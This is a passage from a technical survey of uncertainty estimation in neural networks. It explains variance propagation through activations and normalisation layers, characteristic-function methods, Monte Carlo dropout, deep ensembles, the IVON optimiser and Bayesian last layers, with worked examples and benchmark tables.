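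With a standard Gaussian input, a mean-only pass outputs 0. The exact mean is $\phi(0) = 0.399$, because the positive half of the distribution passes through unchanged and the negative half becomes 0. The average squared output is 0.5, so the exact variance is $0.5 - 0.399^2 = 0.341$. The table also shows results for input means further from the kink, all with an input variance of 1.

| Input mean | Mean-only output | Exact mean | Exact variance | First-order variance |
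|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.341 | undefined |
| 2 | 2 | 2.008 | 0.960 | 1 |

The last column uses the first-order rule, also called the delta rule, which replaces the function $g$ by its tangent at the mean:

$$\mu' = g(\mu), \qquad \sigma'^2 = g'(\mu)^2\sigma^2.$$

Linearization works for any differentiable function and is accurate when the input's spread is small enough that the function is nearly linear over it. ReLU's slope is undefined at 0, so for an input with mean 0 and variance 1, the method gives an output variance of 0 using the slope on the left and 1 using the slope on the right. Linearization also gives the same means as a mean-only pass, so the prediction is not corrected for the spread.

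That can help when someone wants to add uncertainty estimates to a trained network without changing its predictions. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) uses the first-order rule with diagonal variances for this. It replaces some of the network's activation functions with modules that output a Gaussian, and carries the variance forward through the remaining frozen layers.

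A logistic unit needs a different approximation, because the average of a sigmoid over a Gaussian has no simple formula. Shekhovtsov and colleagues start from the fact that a random logistic unit behaves as if it drew a threshold from a logistic distribution, which has variance $\pi^2/3 \approx 3.29$, and switched on when its weighted sum exceeded the threshold. If the weighted sum has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between sum and threshold has variance $\sigma^2 + \pi^2/3$. Treating that difference as logistic gives

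$$\mu' \approx S\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1 + 3\sigma^2/\pi^2}}\right).$$

This is the ordinary sigmoid with its input scaled down, and more uncertain inputs are scaled down more. For the AND gate with two inputs at 0.5, the weighted sum has mean $-2.94$ and variance 17.3, so the rule divides the mean by 2.5 and outputs 0.24. The exact probability is 0.26, and the mean-only output is 0.05. With both inputs at 0.75, the rule doesn't help, because the mean of the sum is 0 and any rescaling still gives 0.5.

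Given the same uncertain input, a random logistic unit and a deterministic one have outputs with the same mean but different variances. For a standard Gaussian input, the random unit's output has a variance of 0.25, because it is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the deterministic unit's output has a variance of about 0.04.

For softmax, the simplest rule rescales each input separately in the same way. Suppose two classes have scores with means of 2 and 0, each with a variance of 4. Ignoring the variance gives the first class a probability of 0.88, while the simple rule gives 0.79. A fuller rule uses the difference between the scores, which has a variance of 8, and gives 0.75.

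### Fast dropout

The output of a ReLU is not Gaussian, because its distribution is a spike at 0 plus part of a bell curve. The justification for the Gaussian assumption is that the next layer adds up many such outputs, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many independent terms is close to Gaussian even when the terms are not.

In *Fast dropout training*, Wang and Manning (2013) applied this to dropout. Suppose 100 units each output 1, each has a weight of 0.1, and dropout keeps each with probability 0.5. The weighted sum then has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, and its distribution is nearly Gaussian. The method uses this Gaussian instead of switching units off at random many times. *Deep Active Learning with Adaptive Acquisition* (2019) describes how this repeats across layers. The Gaussian determines the mean and variance after the nonlinear function, and those determine the Gaussian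 for the next layer.

Duvenaud (2013), in *ICML Highlight*, put the speedup from fast dropout at roughly ten times under certain conditions. Fast dropout saves time by needing fewer passes through the data, although each pass takes longer. *Efficient batchwise dropout training using submatrices* (2015) cites figures for fast dropout of 1.5 times as long per pass as ordinary dropout and a test error of 1.29% on handwritten digits after 100 passes. The paper's own method, which switches off the same units for a whole batch of images, reached 1.22% after 100 passes, and 200 of its passes took less time than 100 of fast dropout's. The tenfold figure therefore depends heavily on which version of dropout is used for comparison.

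Shekhovtsov and colleagues later tried their own formulas for dropout in a deeper network on CIFAR-10. Ordinary dropout did not improve validation accuracy at the higher of two drop rates within the fixed training schedule, while the version that propagated variances clearly improved it and didn't slow training. They call the comparison limited, and the network had no batch normalisation, which most networks of the time would have used.

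### Testing the approximation layer by layer

Shekhovtsov and colleagues also compared the formulas with sampling, layer by layer, in trained networks, because better accuracy after training doesn't show that the variances are right. For each image they ran 1,000 random passes to measure every unit's true mean and standard deviation. They then computed the same quantities in a single pass, with and without variances.

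The table covers LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits, and a deeper network for CIFAR-10 photographs. The KL columns show how far the computed class probabilities are from the sampled ones. The last column gives the ratio of the estimated standard deviation to the true one, both taken just before the softmax.

| Network and source of randomness | KL, mean-only | KL, with variances | Estimated / true standard deviation |
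|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, input noise of variance 0.1 | 5.09 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| LeNet, random logistic units | 6.0 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, input noise of variance 0.01 | 4.42 | 1.71 | 0.07 |
| CIFAR-10, dropout of 20% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, random logistic units | 3.46 | 0.21 | 0.99 |

On LeNet with noisy inputs, the fuller softmax rule reduced the KL divergence further, from 0.07 to 0.03. Passing on variances improved the class probabilities in every case reported, and the gain was large even for random units in the deep network.

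Variance propagation failed for input noise in the deep network. The estimated standard deviation matched the true one after the first convolution, but fell to 0.59 of the true value after the second, 0.37 after the third and 0.07 at the end. The final prediction therefore appeared about fourteen times more certain than it was.

### Why ignored correlations shrink the variance

The diagonal shortcut causes most of this. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, by Kuang and Lin, gives the simplest case, a network that copies one standard Gaussian input into $m$ hidden units and outputs their average. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1. The diagonal shortcut treats the copies as independent and computes a variance of $1/m$. With 100 copies, the estimated standard deviation is a tenth of the true one.

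Weak correlations cause similar errors when there are many inputs. If a unit adds $m$ inputs with equal weights and equal variances, and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the true variance is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times the diagonal estimate. For 100 inputs and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 10.9, so the estimated standard deviation is 0.30 times the true one. The same error in the next layer compounds the underestimate, reducing the ratio to about 0.09.

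Noise in the input produces this kind of correlation because neighbouring units in a convolutional network read overlapping patches of pixels, so one noisy pixel affects many of them at once. Passing variance through the layers is more accurate with dropout or random units because every layer adds fresh, independent noise. Shekhovtsov and colleagues find that this noise outweighs the noise from earlier layers.

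The diagonal estimate can also be too large. If a unit subtracts one copy of an input from another, the true variance is zero, but the diagonal estimate is twice the variance of the input. The diagonal assumption is plausible in an untrained network because, with random weights, positive and negative terms roughly cancel. After training, this cancellation can no longer be relied on. In the trained LeNet, the estimated standard deviation fell to 0.63 of the true value even with a noise variance of 0.0001, where nonlinearity hardly matters.

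Underestimating the variance also makes the means less accurate, because the ReLU and sigmoid rules use the variance to correct the means. At the end of the CIFAR-10 network, the means were off by 2.59 true standard deviations when only means were passed through the layers, and by 1.43 when variances were passed too.

### Keeping the covariances

Layers can keep track of correlations by passing on the full covariance matrix. Weighted sums are then exact, but the nonlinear step needs the covariance of every pair of outputs. For ReLU, *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) derives this covariance in closed form, using the probability that two correlated Gaussian variables are both positive. Earlier exact results were infinite series that had to be truncated. For two standard Gaussian inputs, ReLU changes a correlation of 0.5 to 0.43 and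 a correlation of $-0.5$ to $-0.31$. The negative correlation shrinks more because ReLU sets each input's negative values to zero, and those are the values at which the other input tends to be large.

For a network with one hidden ReLU layer, fixed weights and Gaussian input, the formulas give the exact mean and variance of the output. Thompson and McCrory checked this on a network with 12 hidden units that predicts the health of lithium-ion cells. As they increased the number of random samples from a thousand to a million, the gap between the sampled and calculated values shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as sampling error does.

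The calculation stops being exact at the second hidden layer. Its inputs are sums of rectified Gaussians, which aren't Gaussian, so their means and covariances no longer determine the mean and covariance of the ReLU's outputs. Moment matching therefore approximates each layer's distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance.

Kuang and Lin derive exact formulas for passing the mean and variance through several activation functions, including ReLU and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers), and through residual layers. Residual layers need care because they add the input to an output that depends on it. For $y = x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with a standard Gaussian $x$, adding the variances as if the terms were independent gives $1 + 0.341 = 1.341$. But the covariance between $x$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ is 0.5 and counts twice, so the true variance is 2.341.

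They tested the method on 36 kinds of random multi-layer network, with three levels of input variance. With large input variance, the first-order rule's KL divergence was typically about 340 times as high as that of exact matching. With small variance, where the first-order rule should do well, exact matching was still better in all 32 cases that could be compared. The KL divergence was measured against a Gaussian with the true mean and covariance, so these ratios reflect errors in the moments but not in the shape of the distribution.

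The error also has a guaranteed bound when the activation functions are smooth. Halving the standard deviation of the input cuts this bound by a factor of 16 for exact moment matching and by a factor of 4 for the first-order rule. The bound doesn't cover ReLU, and it is weak when the input variance is large. Kuang and Lin construct a network on which their own method fails. A hidden unit outputs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next unit switches on only above 3, so it never switches on. Moment matching replaces the hidden unit's output with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 about 2.3% of the time, and a large enough output weight can make the resulting error arbitrarily large.

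They also point out that a network trained with a wrong propagation formula can adjust its weights until the formula gives good predictions, so benchmark scores can't establish that the formula is accurate. In their test on Bayesian networks with one hidden layer, they therefore trained the networks by sampling before comparing the formulas' results with the sampled output.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) go beyond the covariance and pass on higher cumulants, which measure skew and other departures from a Gaussian. They estimate the average output of ReLU networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. In a network with four hidden layers of 256 units, their best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The algorithms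 also did best on rare events, which sampling needs a huge number of draws to produce.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for polynomial activation functions, a fixed depth and a sufficiently strict error target, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width $n$. They conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order $K$ leaves an error of order $(L/n)^K$ at depth $L$, so a network should be much wider than it is deep. They also assume random weights, which make the problem easier because the covariance between two different units is typically only about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The shrinking variances in Shekhovtsov and colleagues' trained networks suggest that this assumption is the most likely to fail in practice.

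### Calibrated variance propagation for transformers

Full covariances take too much memory to store in large models. Wieczorek and colleagues estimate that a transformer would need between a thousand and a hundred thousand times the memory of an ordinary pass. Practical one-pass methods therefore keep only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which holds the variances. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) uses this shortcut to run Bayesian networks without repeated sampling. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) carries variances through a flow-matching model, which generates data by moving random noise along velocities that a network computes. This takes about as much compute as a deterministic run, but the generated sample follows only the mean velocity, and the variance is recorded separately.

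Wieczorek and colleagues' method, Calibrated Variance Propagation, uses the diagonal shortcut and then corrects for it. It applies to networks that have already learned a mean and a variance for each weight. The main alternatives are the mean network, which sets every weight to its mean, and averaging the outputs of several passes with randomly drawn weights. Streamlining, an earlier one-pass method, uses first-order rules throughout, so its means are identical to the mean network's until the final layer.

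The new part is a rule for normalisation layers. Layer normalisation takes the $D$ features at one position, subtracts their average, and divides by their standard deviation $s$ across features. Streamlining computes $s$ from the means alone. Wieczorek and colleagues use the expected value of its square,

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2(x)] = s^2(\mu_x) + \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{D}\right)\bar\sigma^2,$$

where $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the features. Once the divisor is a fixed number, the layer is just a weighted sum and the linear rule applies.

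Suppose the means of many features have a variance of 1 across features, and each feature also has a variance of 3 from uncertainty. The expected $s^2$ is about 4, so the layer divides by 2. A feature whose mean is 1 above the average comes out at 0.5, whereas a rule based on means alone would leave it at 1. The outputs have a variance of 0.25 between their means and 0.75 from uncertainty, which add up to the 1 that a normalised layer should have. Uncertain features get smaller means, and the prediction becomes less confident. On artificial inputs, the rule using the expected $s^2$ agreed closely with 4,000 random samples.

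For activation functions, the method uses Gaussian moments such as the ReLU formulas above. It still makes some simplifications. Attention, which sets how much each position in a transformer draws on the others, computes those proportions from means only, and residual connections add variances as if their two branches were independent. To compensate for the resulting errors, Wieczorek and colleagues multiply the variances by an adjustable factor before each activation function and normalisation layer, and fit these factors on held-out data with everything else frozen.

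The fitted factor applied to the final scores was above 100 for one model and below 0.1 for another, so the propagated variances are better treated as a raw signal that needs calibrating than as an estimate of the true spread. Without any calibration, the average calibration error over six benchmarks rises from 2.19 to 4.06 percentage points.

A single pass takes 2.2 to 2.9 times as long as an ordinary one and needs about twice the memory. The table compares it with four random passes and with temperature scaling, which runs the mean network once and divides its final scores by one fitted number. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. Coverage is the percentage of inputs the model can answer, starting with those it is most confident about, while keeping its error rate at 0.5% or less.

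| Task (model) | Calibration error: temperature scaling | Four passes | Calibrated propagation | Coverage: temperature scaling | Four passes | Calibrated propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (ResNet-50) | 1.34 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 10.2 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (ViT) | 2.80 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 37.4 | 44.9 | 45.1 |
| Reasoning about image pairs (BEiT-3) | 1.21 | 3.93 | 1.27 | 8.5 | 14.0 | 14.6 |
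| Questions about images (ViLT) | 7.68 | 2.06 | 3.69 | 2.5 | 10.5 | 10.8 |

On ImageNet, plain temperature scaling matches the method's calibration error with about a third of the compute. The method keeps an advantage of 0.6 points in coverage, with a standard error of 0.5 on each coverage figure, and 0.3 points in accuracy (77.5% against 77.2%). Few people would use the compute of nearly three passes for gains this small.

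The case for propagating variance is stronger on the other tasks, where coverage rises by 6 to 8 points over temperature scaling. A single temperature raises or lowers the confidence of all predictions together and hardly changes their ranking by confidence, whereas propagated variances differ from input to input. Coverage is about the same as with four random passes, so the advantage over them is mainly speed. For questions about images, the four passes are clearly better calibrated. Wieczorek and colleagues tested only classification and question answering with a fixed set of answers, and left text generation to future work.

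### Carrying the whole distribution

All of these one-pass methods for Bayesian networks summarise a layer by means and variances, and usually treat the result as Gaussian. The single ReLU unit shows the error this can cause. With a standard Gaussian input, its output exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance, 0.399 and 0.341, exceeds 3 with probability of about 0.000004, some 300 times less. It also puts about a quarter of its probability below 0, although the unit's output is never negative. Summing many units makes the Gaussian more accurate near the centre of the distribution, but the error can persist in the tails, especially when a few rarely active units produce the extreme values.

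CF-Prop, the method of Thompson and colleagues, passes on characteristic functions instead. The characteristic function of a random quantity $X$ is

$$\varphi_X(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{itX}\big],$$

and it determines the entire distribution, including any skew and heavy tails. Its practical advantage is that the characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of their characteristic functions. The calculation for one layer with uncertain weights goes as follows:

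1. Multiply the characteristic functions of the weights, each scaled by its input, to get that of every unit's weighted sum.
2. Apply ReLU, which keeps the positive part of the distribution and moves all the negative probability to a spike at 0. For Gaussian weights this step has a closed formula.
3. Scale each unit by its output weight and multiply again to get the characteristic function of the output.
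4. Convert the result to a probability density with a Fourier transform, if one needs the density.

Training can often skip the last step, because for several common losses the required averages are values or derivatives of the characteristic function at a few points.

Thompson and colleagues compared CF-Prop with two Gaussian moment-matching methods on the same trained network, so that only the propagation differed. In a toy regression with no training data between $-1$ and 1, all the methods agreed with sampling where there were data, but in the gap only CF-Prop matched sampling, and the Gaussian methods gave too little uncertainty. With 128 units in the layer, the probabilities from one Gaussian method differed from sampled ones by at most 0.017 for an average test input and 0.064 for the worst. Errors of that size don't matter for most purposes, but they are large compared with the probability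 of a rare event.

The most striking example uses French motor insurance claims and layers of 16 units. For a driver with a bad claims record, the Gaussian method underestimated the probability of a claim above 80,000 euros by a factor of $10^8$. Averaging 1,000 random samples was just as far off, and sampling needed $10^{11}$ samples to match CF-Prop. These errors are measured against the fitted model's own distribution, so the comparison shows that CF-Prop computes what the model implies, not that the model is right about large claims. There is some evidence on that from held-out claims, where CF-Prop's predictions were better than the Gaussian method's by 0.069 nats per claim overall and by about 41 nats per claim on the largest 0.1%.

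The results for image classification are mixed. Thompson and colleagues trained different final layers on top of a frozen network. On CIFAR-100, the layer trained with characteristic functions had a calibration error of 3.1%, compared with 4.8% for the next best method and 5.6% for an ordinary deterministic layer. Its accuracy was 81.3%, slightly below the ordinary layer's 81.7%. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 2.5%, no better than the ordinary layer's, while the two moment-matching methods reached about 1.4%. The characteristic-function method is also only partly exact for classification, because the loss has no closed form and training uses a lower bound instead.

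CF-Prop is exact for one ReLU layer with uncertain weights if the layer's input is known, its output weights are fixed, and the weights of different units are independent. The units are then independent of each other, which allows the multiplication in step 3. The units of a second uncertain layer would not be independent, because they would all share the same random inputs. Thompson and colleagues say that ignoring these correlations is the method's greatest limitation, so for now CF-Prop fits best as the last hidden layer of an otherwise deterministic network.

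## Uncertainty about the weights: Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

Variance propagation computes how uncertain weights affect a network's output, but it needs a distribution over the weights. Bayesian training, dropout and ensembles all provide one, and researchers disagree about how closely each approximates the posterior.

### Random weights in deterministic units

If the weights are uncertain, every activation is random even when every unit is deterministic. A unit in the first hidden layer computes a fixed function of its input and weights, so a distribution over the weights gives its activation a distribution. Units in later layers have random inputs as well as random weights.

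Stochastic units draw new noise for each input, whereas one draw of the weights applies to all inputs. Suppose a unit outputs $wx$, where $w$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. If the draw is 2.2, the outputs for inputs of 3 and 10 are 6.6 and 22, both above their means of 6 and 20. Learning the right output for one input therefore reduces the uncertainty about the output for the other.

### The predictive integral and its two shortcuts

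A Bayesian network averages its predictions over the posterior on its weights $\theta$ given the training data $D$, but nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Practical methods first replace the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\theta)$, often an independent Gaussian for each weight. Monte Carlo sampling then draws $M$ sets of weights and averages their predictions:

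$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, \theta_m), \qquad \theta_m \sim q(\theta).$$

The other shortcut is the mean network, which sets every weight to its mean and runs once.

Suppose uncertain weights make the input of a sigmoid output unit Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The mean network outputs 0.88, but the exact average output is 0.78. Single draws of the output have a standard deviation of 0.25, so an average of four draws is typically off by 0.12, slightly more than the mean network's error of 0.11.

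Real networks show a similar trade-off. On ImageNet photographs, Wieczorek and colleagues measured an accuracy of 77.2% for a mean network, 76.4% for two draws and 76.9% for four. The calibration error fell from 3.5 percentage points to 1.2 with two draws and 1.6 with four.

The mean network can fail completely if $q$ covers several distant settings of the weights. The function $v\tanh(wx)$ is the same for $v = w = 1$ and for $v = w = -1$. If $q$ gives each setting probability 1/2, every draw computes $\tanh(x)$, but the mean weights are zero, so the mean network outputs 0 for every input. A single Gaussian around one of the two settings avoids this problem.

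### Disagreement between predictions

The epistemic part of a prediction's entropy is what remains after subtracting the average entropy within the sampled networks, or members. It also measures how much the members disagree, because it equals the average KL divergence of their predictions $p_m$ from the averaged prediction $\bar p$:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

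If two sets of weights predict probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the average is 0.5, and disagreement accounts for 0.64 of the 0.69 nats of total uncertainty. If both predict 0.5, the average and the total are the same, but there is no disagreement. A single observed outcome favours one set of weights over the other by 99 to 1 in the first case and favours neither in the second. Disagreement is therefore useful for choosing which examples to label next, and is usually called BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement).

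Calling the two parts aleatoric and epistemic assumes that the uncertainty the members share is real randomness. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, object that this shared uncertainty also includes whatever no member can learn. Suppose the context fully determines whether the next symbol is 0 or 1, but every member ignores the context and gives each a probability of 0.5. The formula then gives 0.69 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and no disagreement, although a better model could predict every symbol. It is therefore better to treat disagreement as the part of epistemic uncertainty that this set of models can reveal.

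The measured amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on the formula. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prefer to measure the spread as the average loss of the members minus the loss of their pooled prediction. For predictions of 0.55 and 0.45, this is 0.005 nats, the same as BALD. For 0.99 and 0.01, it is 1.61 nats, compared with 0.64 for BALD, because a confident member has a large loss when it is wrong.

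### Dropout at prediction time

Dropout keeps each unit with probability $p$ during training. The standard way to predict is to keep all the units and multiply their outgoing weights by $p$. A unit's average output under dropout is $p$ times its activation, so this method passes on only the means.

For example, suppose a ReLU unit has two inputs of 1, each with a weight of 2, and a bias of $-3$, and dropout keeps each input with probability 0.5. The unit outputs 1 when both inputs survive and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 0.25. Halving the weights gives a sum of $-1$ and an output of 0.

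Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, propose leaving dropout on at prediction time and running the network many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and its uncertainty is their variance plus a constant for noise in the data. This method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs no retraining, and the passes can run in parallel.

They justify the method by treating a weight matrix with randomly zeroed columns as a draw from $q(\theta)$. They show that training with dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a layered model that defines a distribution over functions. In one test they trained networks with 1,024 units per hidden layer on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extrapolated far beyond the data. Standard dropout predicted a nonsensical value with high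 confidence. Monte Carlo dropout's prediction was no better, but its large variance indicated that the prediction was unreliable.

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior must depend on the training data, whereas people often fix the dropout rate in advance. They find it more plausible to regard dropout as an average over many networks that share weights than as approximate Bayesian inference.

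When the dropout rate is fixed, the spread of a network's outputs can depend on the size of the network and not on the amount of data, as an example with one weight shows. If the data follow $y = 2x$ exactly and dropout keeps the input half the time, the weight that minimises squared error is 2. For $x = 1$ the network then outputs 2 on half of its passes and 0 on the rest, so the standard deviation is 1. It is the same after ten training examples as after ten million, while a true posterior would narrow towards a weight of 2. Feeding the network 100 copies of the input, each with its own weight and its own dropout, reduces the standard deviation to about 0.2.

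Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, add that dropout has a variational interpretation but doesn't optimise the variational objective directly. Even if Gal and Ghahramani's derivation is right, dropout can approximate the posterior poorly, because minimising a divergence only finds the best distribution of the permitted form. With a fixed dropout rate, all the permitted distributions may be far from the posterior.

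### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that someone trains separately and averages. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks by default. Each starts from different random weights and sees the full training set in a different order. (Giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse, since a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.) For regression, each network outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the ensemble's variance is

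$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2,$$

where $\mu_*$ is the average of the means. If two networks predict means of 1 and 3, each with variance 0.5, the ensemble predicts a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.5, of which 1 comes from disagreement.

Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble approximates a posterior. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. Bayesian averaging assumes that one model in the chosen class is true and gradually shifts the weight to that model as data accumulate. An ensemble combines models, so it can do better when none of them is true. For example, if one of two models fits the data better by an average of 0.01 nats per example, Bayesian averaging favours it by about 22,000 to 1 after 1,000 examples, while an ensemble still weights the two equally.

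Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue in *Position* for sampling from the posterior, and accept ensembles as a valid posterior approximation only in special cases. They object that ensembles have no principled weighting and ignore the uncertainty around each solution. But they also call the average over an ensemble's diverse solutions a powerful approximation to Bayesian averaging, and recommend using its members as starting points for sampling.

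Their evidence suggests that exploring around each solution helps. In a small regression task, one Markov chain of 1,000 samples predicted about as well as 35 separately trained networks and took less time. For an image classifier with 11 million weights, sampling gave the correct label an average log-probability of $-0.26$, compared with $-0.30$ for an ensemble. This suggests that an ensemble is a useful but rough approximation to the posterior, and good predictions alone can't show that the approximation is accurate.

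### IVON: learning a variance for every weight

Early variational methods for weights were hard to scale because their gradients were noisy and they took longer to train. IVON, the optimiser of Shen and colleagues, learns a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight at nearly the cost of Adam, a standard optimiser. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw every weight from its Gaussian and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss at the drawn weights $\theta$.
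2. Estimate the curvature of the loss in each weight as $g\,(\theta - m)/\sigma^2$, and add this to a running average $h$.
3. Move each mean against the smoothed gradient, with smaller steps where the curvature is high.
4. Set $\sigma = 1/\sqrt{N(h + \delta)}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ is the strength of the weight decay.

The curvature estimate works because the same displacement changes the gradient more where the loss curves more sharply. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, the gradient is $a\theta$ and the estimate averages exactly $a$, which is the curvature. With a million examples, a weight with $h + \delta = 1$ has a standard deviation of 0.001, and one with $h + \delta = 0.01$ has a standard deviation of 0.01. This spread shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the spread from fixed-rate dropout.

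Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. The largest, with 773 million weights, reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 when trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Averaging over draws lowered perplexity further, but only with more than eight.

On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 26 million weights trained with IVON reached 77.5% accuracy when predictions were averaged over 64 draws of the weights, compared with 75.2% for AdamW and 76.6% for plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). IVON's mean network alone reached 77.3%, so most of the accuracy gain came from how IVON trains. Averaging helped calibration more, reducing the calibration error from 3.5% to 2.2%.

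The next table compares methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a much smaller network. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the successive values of the weights during ordinary training. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the final weights, and here it is applied only to the last layer.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 4.0% |
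| Last-layer Laplace | 91.5% | 0.284 | 3.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.8% |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 2.4% |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.8% |
| Deep ensemble, five networks | 93.6% | 0.198 | 1.4% |
| Five IVON networks | 94.4% | 0.179 | 2.9% |

IVON is the best method that trains only one network, though Monte Carlo dropout matches its calibration. Combining five IVON networks gives the best accuracy and likelihood but worse calibration than a single IVON network, probably because averaging lowers confidence while raising accuracy.

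A competition at NeurIPS 2021 measured how closely each method's predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which took hundreds of specialised processors to compute. A combination of networks trained with an earlier version of IVON won both tracks. IVON still works poorly with batch normalisation.

### Bayesian last layers

A cheaper option is to keep a distribution only over the last layer's weights. The rest of the network turns an input into a list of features $\phi$, and the output is a weighted sum of these plus noise. If the last layer's weights have mean $\bar w$ and covariance $S$, and the noise has variance $\Sigma$, the prediction for regression is exactly Gaussian:

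$$p(y \mid x) = \mathcal{N}\big(\bar w^{\top}\phi,\ \phi^{\top} S \phi + \Sigma\big).$$

Suppose the training data have reduced the variance of one feature's weight to 0.01 and left the other's at 1, and the two weights are uncorrelated. An input with features (1, 0) then adds 0.01 to the output variance, and one with features (0, 1) adds 1. However, if the earlier layers map an unfamiliar input to familiar features, the output variance stays low. Thompson and colleagues add that such a classifier can express uncertainty only around boundaries that are linear in the features.

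Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, train the last layer by raising a variational bound without sampling. The extra computation grows with the square of the number of features, or linearly if the covariance is diagonal. On CIFAR-100 with a wide 28-layer residual network, the calibration error fell from 10.7% for an ordinary network to 4.0%. The negative log-likelihood barely improved, from 0.94 to 0.91, while dropout reached 0.76 and an ensemble 0.67.

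The method is better suited to choosing actions. Harrison and colleagues tested it on a task in which a program must learn which of five actions gives the most reward in each situation. The program draws one set of last-layer weights from their distribution, takes the action that looks best under those weights, and updates the distribution. In the hardest version of the task, it missed 24% as much reward as random choices would have, compared with 38% for the best rival.

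They also put Bayesian last layers on features from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With small training sets, these layers had clearly better likelihood and calibration than an ordinary small network on the same features.

### GAPA: uncertainty in the activations of a frozen network

GAPA, the method of *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, adds variances to a frozen network and computes them from the training inputs. It runs these inputs through the network once and stores the weighted sums that enter a chosen layer. It then treats each unit's activation function as known at the stored points and uncertain elsewhere, using a Gaussian process whose mean is the original function. The predictions therefore stay the same, and the variance grows with distance from the stored points. With one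 stored point and a standard choice of scale, the variance at distance $d$ is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2.

To save time, GAPA compresses the stored points into clusters and uses only the 50 nearest cluster centres for each new input. It had the best likelihood on three regression datasets, though only narrowly on two of them. On CIFAR-10 with a 56-layer residual network, GAPA lowered the negative log-likelihood from 0.252 to 0.230, but a simple variational method reached 0.188 in about a third of GAPA's test time. On handwritten digits, where the original network was already well calibrated, GAPA raised the calibration error from 0.5% to 1.6%.

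In the largest test, GAPA was attached to LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, and stored about 12 million points from Wikipedia text. GAPA's uncertainty separated Wikipedia from other web text better than any single rescaling of the model's own scores did. But according to the paper, the web text was probably similar to text LLaMA had been trained on. The variance therefore measures distance from the stored data, which need not match what the model has failed to learn. It also doesn't depend on labels, so it is zero at every stored point, however weak the evidence from a single label is.

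### Large language models

Bayesian inference over all the weights of a large language model is impractical, so most recent work covers only the small set of weights trained during fine-tuning. LoRA, the usual technique, freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) lists three main options. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian around the fine-tuned matrices, BLoB trains a variational posterior over them, and LoRA ensembles train several sets of these matrices independently.

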